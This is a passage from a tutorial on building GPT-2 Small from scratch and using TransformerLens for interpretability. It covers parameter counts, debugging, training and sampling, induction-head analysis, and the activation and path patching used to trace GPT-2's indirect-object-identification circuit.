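The shapes go from $n \times 768$ to $n \times 3{,}072$ and back. GELU multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones almost to zero, so 2 becomes about 1.95 and −2 becomes about −0.05. Without this nonlinearity, a single $768 \times 768$ matrix could replace the two matrices, and the extra width would not let the layer compute anything more.

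A full layer applies attention and then the MLP, adding each result to the stream:

$$x_{mid} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)), \qquad x_{out} = x_{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x_{mid}))$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so after the last layer the stream at each position is the sum of 25 vectors: the embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A layer's output stays in the stream for all later layers to read, unless one of them writes something that cancels it.

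After a final layer normalization, the unembedding turns each row into logits:

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LN}_f(x)\, W_U$$

$W_U$ is $768 \times 50{,}257$, so the logits are $n \times 50{,}257$. Row $t$ holds the scores for the token at position $t+1$, so one run of the model makes a prediction at every position.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It could use only the current token to predict the next, so at best it would learn how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". The full model still contains this direct path from embedding to unembedding, because the embedding is one of the terms in the sum.

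### Counting the parameters

Counting the entries in every matrix and vector is a quick way to check whether a learner understands the architecture. The 12 heads' query matrices are each $768 \times 64$, so together they have as many entries as one $768 \times 768$ matrix. The same is true of the key, value and output matrices.

| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
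| Position embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 768 × 768, plus 4 × 768 biases | 2,362,368 |
| MLP, one layer | 2 × 768 × 3,072, plus 3,072 + 768 biases | 4,722,432 |
| Layer norms, one layer | 2 × 2 × 768 | 3,072 |
| All 12 layers | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final layer norm | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| **Total with tied embeddings** | | **124,439,808** |
| Separate unembedding | 768 × 50,257 | 38,597,376 |
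| **Total with separate unembedding** | | **163,037,184** |

GPT-2 ties its embeddings, meaning that it uses the transposed token embedding matrix as the unembedding. That is why people usually give the small model's size as 124 million parameters. Code written for interpretability often stores the unembedding as a separate matrix, so a learner who counts the parameters of such a model will get about 163 million, even though the computation is the same. LP's version also has an unembedding bias that GPT-2 lacks, which adds another 50,257 parameters, all zeros. Radford and colleagues list the small model at 117 million, which doesn't match its dimensions.

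The MLPs hold about 46% of the 124 million parameters, attention about 23%, and the token table most of the rest. Much of the best-known work on circuits nevertheless concerns attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and called their limited progress on these layers a major weakness.

### Checking the build

Tests for each component catch many mistakes early. *Transformer Lens*, a learner's account of a similar from-scratch tutorial, reports that running each layer and looking at its output exposed most of the errors. A more demanding check is to copy OpenAI's trained weights into the finished model and compare it with a trusted version of GPT-2.

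LP compared the two models' top predictions over 20 steps of text generation. At each step, both models received the same text, and LP then added the trusted model's choice as the next token, so their inputs would stay identical even if their predictions differed. All 20 predictions matched. At the last step, the largest difference between any two corresponding logits was 0.000107, small enough to be rounding error.

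The second number is better evidence than the first, because a model with a small fault can still agree on the top token when that token's logit is well ahead of the others, as it often is. For example, PyTorch's variance function divides by one less than the number of entries by default. Forgetting to change this shrinks the normalized values by only 0.07% for 768 entries. The text might look the same, but the logits would be off by more than rounding can explain.

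Two settings can spoil the comparison. By default, TransformerLens rewrites GPT-2's weights into an equivalent form that is easier to analyze. LP turned this off to keep the weights as OpenAI trained them. LP also loaded them with an option that ignores missing or unexpected parameter names. This is convenient when the two versions store slightly different things, but it also means that a misspelled name leaves random numbers in that part of the model without causing an error message. Comparing the logits would show that something was wrong, but not which part of the model was affected.

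### Mistakes that still run

Many transformer bugs produce no error message to help locate them, because the wrong calculation still gives a tensor of the right shape.

The attention grid is especially prone to this because both of its sides have length $n$. If a learner applies the softmax down the columns instead of along the rows, the third token's weights in the three-token example become 0.67, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.17, and the first token's weight on itself becomes 0.09. That 0.09 depends on the queries of the second and third tokens, so information from later tokens leaks into an earlier position even though the mask is correct.

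Layer normalization can also leak information from later tokens if the code averages over the positions in the text instead of over each token's 768 numbers. PyTorch broadcasts the result to fit and raises no error, but every token's normalized values then depend on all the others. A simple way to find leaks is to change the last token of a text and check that the logits at all earlier positions stay the same.

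LP's explanatory text contains another error of this kind, although the code is right. The printed formula divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (the paper's name for $\sqrt{d_{head}}$) after the softmax instead of before it. A model built that way would run, but each position's attention weights would add up to one eighth instead of one.

### Training

Comparing outputs with GPT-2 tests the model but not the learner's training code, since OpenAI did the training. To train a model, the learner needs a measure of how bad its predictions are. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

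$$L = -\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \log p(\text{token}_{t+1} \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_t)$$

The sum stops at $n-1$ because nothing follows the last token. The causal mask lets a 1,024-token text provide 1,023 training examples in one forward pass. As LP notes, the last rows of the position table are never trained if no text reaches the maximum length.

In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, where "Paris" had a probability of 86.7%, "France" 11.7% and "Rome" 1.6%, the loss is 0.14 if "Paris" comes next and 4.14 if "Rome" does. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is simple:

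$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If "Paris" is correct, the slopes are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. Training moves each value against its slope, so the logit for "Paris" goes up and the other two go down, "France" the most. PyTorch works backward from these numbers to find the slope for every weight in the model. An optimizer then changes each weight slightly, and the process repeats with new text. Phuong and Hutter give the basic rule as $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\theta$ is all the weights and $\eta$ is a small step size, and say that most people use a refinement called Adam.

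A model that gives all 50,257 tokens the same probability has a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, or about 10.8, so a new model with random weights should start near that value. A much higher starting loss suggests a fault in the initial weights or the loss function.

The loss can fall even when the training code is wrong. If the code compares the logits at each position with the current token instead of the next one, the model learns to repeat its input. Its loss heads toward zero, and the learner may think training has worked until the model generates the same word over and over. Other mistakes only make training worse. *Transformer Lens* describes one in its own training code, which did not reset the gradients (the slopes of the loss) between steps, so PyTorch kept adding new ones to the old.

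### Sampling

To generate text, the program runs the model, picks a next token from the logits at the last position, appends it and runs the model again. The simplest rule is to pick the token with the highest logit every time, but this tends to produce repetition. For example, when prompted with a writer's hope that readers had enjoyed the tutorial, LP's model generated further hopes that they had enjoyed reading it and that they had enjoyed the blog.

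The alternative is to draw a token at random according to its probability, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the token with the highest logit is always chosen, and as $\tau$ grows, all tokens become equally likely. For the same three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Paris" to 98.2%, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 66.5% and raises "Rome" to 9.0%. Dividing attention scores by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ is the same operation with a fixed temperature of 8.

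Random drawing can pick a nonsensical token every few sentences, because tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely can together have enough probability for one of them to be picked that often. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With $k = 2$, "Paris" gets 88.1% and "France" 11.9%. Top-p sampling instead keeps tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches $p$. With $p = 0.8$ it would keep only "Paris", and with $p = 0.9$ it would also keep "France". The number of tokens it keeps therefore depends on the prompt. It might keep one after "The Eiffel Tower is in" but hundreds after "My favorite word is".

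## Finding induction heads in a small model

In the chapter's second main set, Intro to Mech Interp, learners search a trained model for induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. This is a good first project because the answer is known, and learners can check it against both the model's behavior and its weights. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, written by a learner following Hilton's curriculum, reports that the interpretability exercise took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

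### Reading and changing activations

An ordinary PyTorch model returns its logits and discards most of its intermediate results. TransformerLens runs the same calculation but puts a named hook point at every activation. A hook point does nothing until the user attaches a function to it, called a hook. The hook receives the activation and can either record it or return a replacement, which the model uses in the rest of the calculation.

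The exercises in this section mostly use two commands. `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns the logits and all the activations, stored by name. For a 33-token text, the attention weights of one GPT-2 layer form a 12 × 33 × 33 grid, whose axes are the head, the position it writes to and the position it reads from. `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for a single run and then removes them.

In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda uses a hook to set one head's value vectors to zero in GPT-2's first layer. The loss on a sample sentence rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the correct next token becomes, on average, about 4.3 times less likely. The head is labeled as head 7 in the notebook's text, but the code removes head 8, and this mismatch causes no error message. If a run crashes partway, its hooks can also stay attached and change later results without an error message, so learners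 should clear all hooks when something looks odd.

The TransformerLens README recommends a new system in version 3, TransformerBridge, which covers more than 9,000 models. The older `HookedTransformer` still works but is deprecated. Many hook points have new names in TransformerBridge, and TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a compatibility mode that restores the old ones. The README still lists ARENA's exercises first among its key tutorials.

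### How two heads continue a pattern

Many surnames could follow "Michael", but if "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in the text, "Jordan" is a good guess the next time "Michael" comes up. More generally, if a text contains A, then B, and later A again, an induction head raises the logit of B.

To do this, the head has to attend from the second A to B, but these two positions have nothing in common at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. B's embedding contains no information about the token before it, so a head in an earlier layer has to supply that information.

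This earlier head is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the token before and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the current position's residual stream. The residual stream at B's position then encodes both B and the A that came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its queries from the current token and its keys from the previous token's identity, so the query at the second A matches the key at B. The induction head therefore attends to B and copies it into the prediction.

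Take the text A B C A, with a special start token in front. Suppose a match gives a score of 6 and everything else gives 0. The induction head's attention from the last A is then:

| Position | Token | Predecessor, from the first head | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.25% |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.25% |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 99.0% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.25% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.25% |

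If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, B gains 4.95 and C gains 0.01. If their logits are otherwise equal, B becomes about 140 times as likely as C. The calculation is the same for any tokens A and B, so the head can continue pairs that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues found that when there is no earlier copy, the head attends to the first token and does nothing.

One layer is not enough, because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and none can use another's output.

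GPT-2 also seems to have a second way of doing this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. It attends to B either way, so you can't tell from its attention pattern which way the model used.

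### A test with random tokens

In ordinary text, a model might predict "Jordan" from memory. The standard test prevents this by using a block of $L$ random tokens, repeated once. In the first half, earlier tokens don't help the model predict the next one. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from GPT-2's whole vocabulary, the best strategy is a uniform guess, which gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, or about 10.8 nats per token, the same as for an untrained model. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) GPT-2's loss should be somewhat higher, because it gives more probability to common tokens. The demo notebook draws from only 9,000 tokens, for which a uniform guess would give a loss of 9.1 nats, so a learner should check the token range before comparing a plot with the 10.8 line.

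In the second half, the loss should fall steeply. A model that gives the right token a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11. The first token of the second half stays unpredictable because the model has no evidence yet that the sequence is repeating.

The fall in loss shows that the model can copy, but not which heads are responsible. The second copy of token $i$ is at position $L+i$, and the token that followed the first copy is at position $i+1$. The distance between them is $L-1$, or 49 for a block of 50. A head's induction score is its average attention to that place:

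$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} A_{L+i,\;i+1}$$

$A$ is the head's grid of attention weights. The code below computes the score for every head in GPT-2 Small, assuming the learner has loaded it as `model`. The code is an illustration and does not come from ARENA.

```python
L = 50
block = torch.randint(0, 50257, (10, L))
tokens = torch.cat([block, block], dim=1)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

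for layer in range(12):
    pattern = cache[f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_pattern"]
    second_half = pattern[:, :, L:, :]
    stripe = second_half.diagonal(offset=1, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)
    print(layer, stripe.mean(dim=(0, 2)))
```

A perfect induction head would score 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. In the demo notebook, head 5 in layer 5 (counting from 0) of GPT-2 Small stands out. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured eight small open models and found top scores between 0.869 and 0.978.

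Researchers haven't agreed on a cutoff for induction heads, so a count of them means little unless the cutoff is stated. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head that scores above 0.3, while Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2% of heads in each model.

### Attention patterns

On a plot of attention weights, a previous-token head appears as a bright line just below the diagonal. An induction head appears as a stripe in the second half, $L-1$ places back. *See the circuit, then prove it*, a learner's guide to ARENA's exercises, treats these patterns as clues that narrow the search before attribution, ablation and a look at the weights.

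An attention pattern shows which tokens a head reads from, but not how much it moves from each. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10% to B, whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and B contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. To account for this, Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector before plotting.

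The attention pattern also can't show what the head does with the token it attends to. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) examined the ten heads with the highest induction scores in a normally trained model with a billion parameters and found that two of them made the correct token less likely. Olsson and colleagues' definition excludes such heads because it requires an induction head both to attend to the right token and to raise its logit.

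### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to a logit. It works because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs. If $c$ is the output of one component at the last position, and $u_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, then

$$z_t = \sum_c \frac{c \cdot u_t}{s} + b_t$$

The number $s$ is the standard deviation that the final layer normalization divides by. By default, `HookedTransformer` folds the other steps of that normalization into the neighboring weights, which also creates the bias $b_t$. For GPT-2 Small, the sum has a term for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, plus terms for the embeddings and the attention biases.

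In the A B C A example, suppose the model's logit for B is 4.7 higher than its logit for C. Attribution might split this difference into 4.9 from the induction head, 0.3 from other heads and −0.5 from the token embedding. The previous-token head would get roughly zero, although the induction head could not find B without it, because attribution counts only what a component writes directly into the prediction and misses its effects through later layers.

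The formula also treats $s$ as fixed, but removing a component would change $s$, so the component's share of the logit is not exactly how much the logit would fall without it. The bias also doesn't belong to any head or MLP layer. The demo notebook shows that in GPT-2 Small, the bias makes " John" about 3.7 times as likely as " Mary" before the prompt has any influence.

### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a prediction depends on a component by removing it. In TransformerLens, this takes a short hook:

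```python
def remove_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 5] = 0
    return z

loss = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, return_type="loss",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", remove_head)])
```

Here `z` holds each head's weighted sum of values, before multiplication by the output matrix. For this test, the learner should look at the loss on the second half of the tokens rather than the average the code returns, because nearly all of that average comes from tokens no head could predict.

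Ablation can detect the previous-token head that attribution misses. When that head is removed, the induction head's keys no longer contain each position's preceding token, so the match fails. But the result depends on how the learner does the ablation. Olsson and colleagues mainly removed a head's output while holding the attention patterns of all later heads fixed. In that test, removing a previous-token head would appear to have almost no effect, because it works by changing a later head's attention pattern.

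The value that replaces a head's output matters too. Zero may be far from anything the head normally produces, so Yin and Steinhardt used each head's average output over their dataset. Their main results also held with zeros.

Removing an important head may have only a small effect, since other heads may do the same job. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from each model and compared how much this hurt copying with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads. In OPT-125M, the effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the random average. In the GPT-2 models, it was weak or not statistically significant. Backup heads may explain the difference. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reduces this problem by removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer at once and comparing the effect with that of removing an equal number of random heads.

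A large effect can also be misleading. When *Reading Without a Reader* removed the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head, copying got worse by about as much as when the head was removed, or more. The paper concludes only that induction circuits contribute to learning from context, and that attention heads may matter no more than MLPs.

### Reading the weights

Patterns, attribution and ablation all describe what happens on particular inputs. A head's weights are the same for every input, so they can show whether it is built to do induction in general. Elhage and colleagues combine a head's four matrices into two:

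$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^T, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes once it attends there. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding turns each into a table of tokens:

$$W_E W_{QK} W_E^T, \qquad W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

Each entry in the first table is the score between a current token and an earlier one, up to a constant. Each entry in the second is how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. For GPT-2, each table has about 2.5 billion entries and would take up 10 gigabytes. But a head has only 64 dimensions, so each table is the product of two thin matrices with 3.2 million entries apiece. TransformerLens's `FactoredMatrix` class handles such products without multiplying them out.

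In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, these tables alone explain some strange errors. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head's attention score depends only on "keep" and the current token ("in" or "at"), and its effect on the logits depends only on "keep" and the next token ("mind" or "bay"). The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

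An induction head's OV table should have large numbers on its diagonal, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues summarized this with eigenvalues, where a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying. They warn that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

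The QK matrix alone can't explain induction, since the match depends on what the previous-token head wrote. When a later head reads an earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues call it composition. Q-composition works through the later head's queries, K-composition through its keys and V-composition through its values. Induction, in its simplest form, uses K-composition. With head 1 in the earlier layer and head 2 in the later one, its strength is

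$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\,(W_{QK}^{2})^T \rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert\;\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert}$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is high when head 1 writes in directions that head 2's keys read. Because random matrices also give a ratio above zero, Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected by chance.

A high ratio only shows that the heads are connected. To check what the connection does, a learner can compute one more table:

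$$W_E\, W_{QK}^{2}\,(W_{OV}^{1})^T\, W_E^T$$

The matrix's rows are current tokens and its columns are predecessors. If the heads perform induction, the largest numbers should be on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues also checked this with eigenvalues, and all the induction heads in their two-layer model were strongly positive for both matching and copying.

The composition scores originally published in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" were wrong because a software bug made them measure a different quantity, which responded mostly to induction. The corrected scores still showed the link between the induction heads and the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also used a head that attended to the last several tokens. A learner who looks only for K-composition in GPT-2 could also miss the position-shifting route, which uses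 Q-composition.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how much of the heads' behavior the simple account explains. He replaced their attention scores with idealized versions and measured how much of the loss from ablation this avoided. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one token back recovered 99%. Making the induction head attend to exact matches, or to the first token, recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. These results, published in his comment with Olsson and colleagues' paper, suggest that real induction heads do more than the simple account describes.

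### What the first studies found

Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues then asked whether induction heads explain most in-context learning in models of any size. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and ran more than 50,000 ablations.

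In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed during the jump.

That could have been a coincidence, so they changed the architecture to make induction easier. Each head could now mix the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

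The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. Mixing gives each key information about the one before it, without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise gain little from extra context, showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the measured in-context learning, probably because it made ordinary predictions worse, so context could improve them more.

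The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for large models, and they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "medium" and correlational. They found some suggestive examples in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching words in a text translated between English, French and German. Another head was tested on made-up sentences that followed four templates, and it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right template.

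### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The circuit is still well supported, but the claim that it drives in-context learning in general is not. One problem was measuring in-context learning by the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Many researchers use the term for a different ability, few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups rarely overlapped, but heads that scored high as one type tended to score fairly high as the other, so removing induction heads also removed some of the function vector mechanism. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with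 more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more.

The older measure gave the opposite result in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues.

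Induction heads might still matter as a step toward a better mechanism, function vector heads. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction makes the function vector mechanism easier to learn.

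Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a loss that rewarded copying much less. They ignored the loss on every token that the model could have predicted from an earlier copy of the same token pair. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. The resulting model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained one at continuing repeated random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the effect depended on which tokens were ignored.

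The altered model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying it, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, the altered model did better than the normal one, with 22.1% against 15.1%. This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require the sudden appearance of many induction heads. Induction may still matter, because the altered model could still copy to some extent. Accuracy was low overall, and the main results come from one training run for each model.

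Other studies have found heads that support or extend induction. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing heads that match longer stretches of context made induction heads learn less from the prompt. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue patterns of abstract variables and suggests their outputs can be seen as function vectors.

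The importance of induction heads also depends on how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models that duplicate layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these models than in a standard one, although function vector heads remained important. *Copy-Paste Language Models* gave models a separate component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the network developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models, and the models with the copying component copied random sequences better.

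## Tracing a circuit by patching activations

A learner can find an induction head with a single attention score, but most behaviors depend on several kinds of heads working in sequence. ARENA's exercises on indirect object identification (IOI) teach learners to trace such a sequence by replicating *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research worked out how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to finish a sentence. ARENA used this replication as its sample material to advertise its seventh run, and suggested that participants might apply the method to other circuits in their final projects.

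### The task

After "When Mary and John went to the shops, John gave a bag to", the model should predict "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. A simple way to get the right answer is to list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference between the two names:

$$LD = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

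The logit difference is positive when the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. It doesn't change when a component raises both names' logits equally, as a component that detects that a name should come next might do. Wang and colleagues built 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small's average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

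### Activation patching

Ablating a head shows whether it matters for anything in the sentence, including the grammar. Activation patching is more selective, because it compares two prompts that differ in one chosen respect. The steps are:

1. Choose a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens. Here the corrupted prompt ends in "Mary gave a bag to", so the right answer is now "John".
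2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure the logit difference, still as "Mary" minus "John".
5. Repeat for every activation of interest.

To make results comparable, researchers rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

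$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the difference from −4 to 2, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A head that pushes toward the wrong name can have a negative score. The code below is an illustration, not taken from ARENA, that patches head 9 in layer 9.

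```python
_, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_tokens)

def restore_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 9] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, :, 9]
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", restore_head)])
diff = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]
score = (diff - corrupted_diff) / (clean_diff - corrupted_diff)
```

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching large pieces first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and single heads later. The example sentence has 15 tokens including the start token, so patching the residual stream at each position before each of the 12 layers takes 180 runs.

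A learner can predict some of these results and use the predictions to check the code. The two prompts are identical before the second mention of a name, so patching any earlier position must give exactly 0. Patching that second mention before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so it must give exactly 1. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position, so patching there must also give 1. Between these layers, the high scores move from the second mention to the final position, which in GPT-2 Small should happen mainly around layers 7 and 8.

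### Patching in the other direction

The learner can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and call the version above denoising. Denoising shows whether an activation is enough to restore the right answer, while noising shows whether it is necessary to keep the right answer. The two methods can give different results.

Suppose heads A and B both feed a later head C, which determines the answer. The table gives the score after patching A alone.

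| How C works | Denoising A (starts at 0) | Noising A (starts at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | 0, no change | 0, answer lost |
| C needs only one of them | 1, answer restored | 1, no change |

If C needs both heads, denoising A alone won't reveal its role, because B is still corrupted. Noising A fails to reveal it when either head is enough for C, because B is still intact. Both cases occur in real models, the first when heads depend on one another in series and the second when heads are redundant.

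The activation copied from a late head already contains whatever earlier heads contributed to it in the clean run, so a high denoising score for the late head doesn't mean that the earlier heads are irrelevant.

### Path patching

Changing one head's output can change every later head, so ordinary patching doesn't show which route the head's effect takes to the answer. Path patching limits the change to one route. ARENA's exercises start with the direct route from one component to the final residual stream.

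Wang and colleagues' version for an attention head uses an original sentence and a new one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the shops, Charlie gave a bag to". It works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run it again on the original sentence. Set the chosen head's output to its value from the new sentence, and hold every other head at its original output. The MLPs and layer normalizations run as usual.
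3. Compare the resulting logit difference with the original one.

Since the other heads can't respond, the change reaches the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. If the learner also froze the MLPs and treated the final normalization's divisor $s$ as fixed, the effect would be

$$\Delta LD = \frac{(h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{orig}}) \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{s}$$

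where $h$ is the head's output at the last position and the $u$ vectors are the two names' columns in the unembedding. This is direct logit attribution, applied to the difference between two runs.

The route can instead end at another head's query, key or value vectors. The learner then does the same frozen run, but only to record those vectors. A fourth run on the original sentence inserts them and computes all later activations normally.

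Suppose replacing head A's output lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1. Patching only the route from A to the final residual stream lowers it to 3.9, and patching only the route from A to head B's queries lowers it to 1.3. A's effect therefore comes mostly from changing where B attends.

Path patching is still fairly coarse because it changes all the routes that share the chosen connection. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a method that isolates a single complete path from the input embeddings to the logits. On this task, the method found the same circuit as earlier work.

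### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. They first patched the path from each head to the final residual stream at the last token. Patching three of them, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, caused large drops in the logit difference. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.) These name mover heads gave on average 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

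Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary. They patched routes into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from the last token to the second "John". When they patched the signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They named them S-inhibition heads because the heads reduce attention to the subject. By patching routes into the S-inhibition heads' values, they then found heads that detect the repeated name.

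| Class | Heads | Writes at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Finds the first "John" and signals a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Sends the same signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | Steers name movers away from "John" |
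| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | Attends to "Mary" and copies it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | Mostly copies names when the name movers are missing |

In this circuit, head 5.5, which copies tokens in the random-token test, mainly helps mark where the first "John" is. So a head's best-known behavior doesn't always show what it contributes to a particular task. The negative name movers are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, to avoid a high loss when it is wrong.

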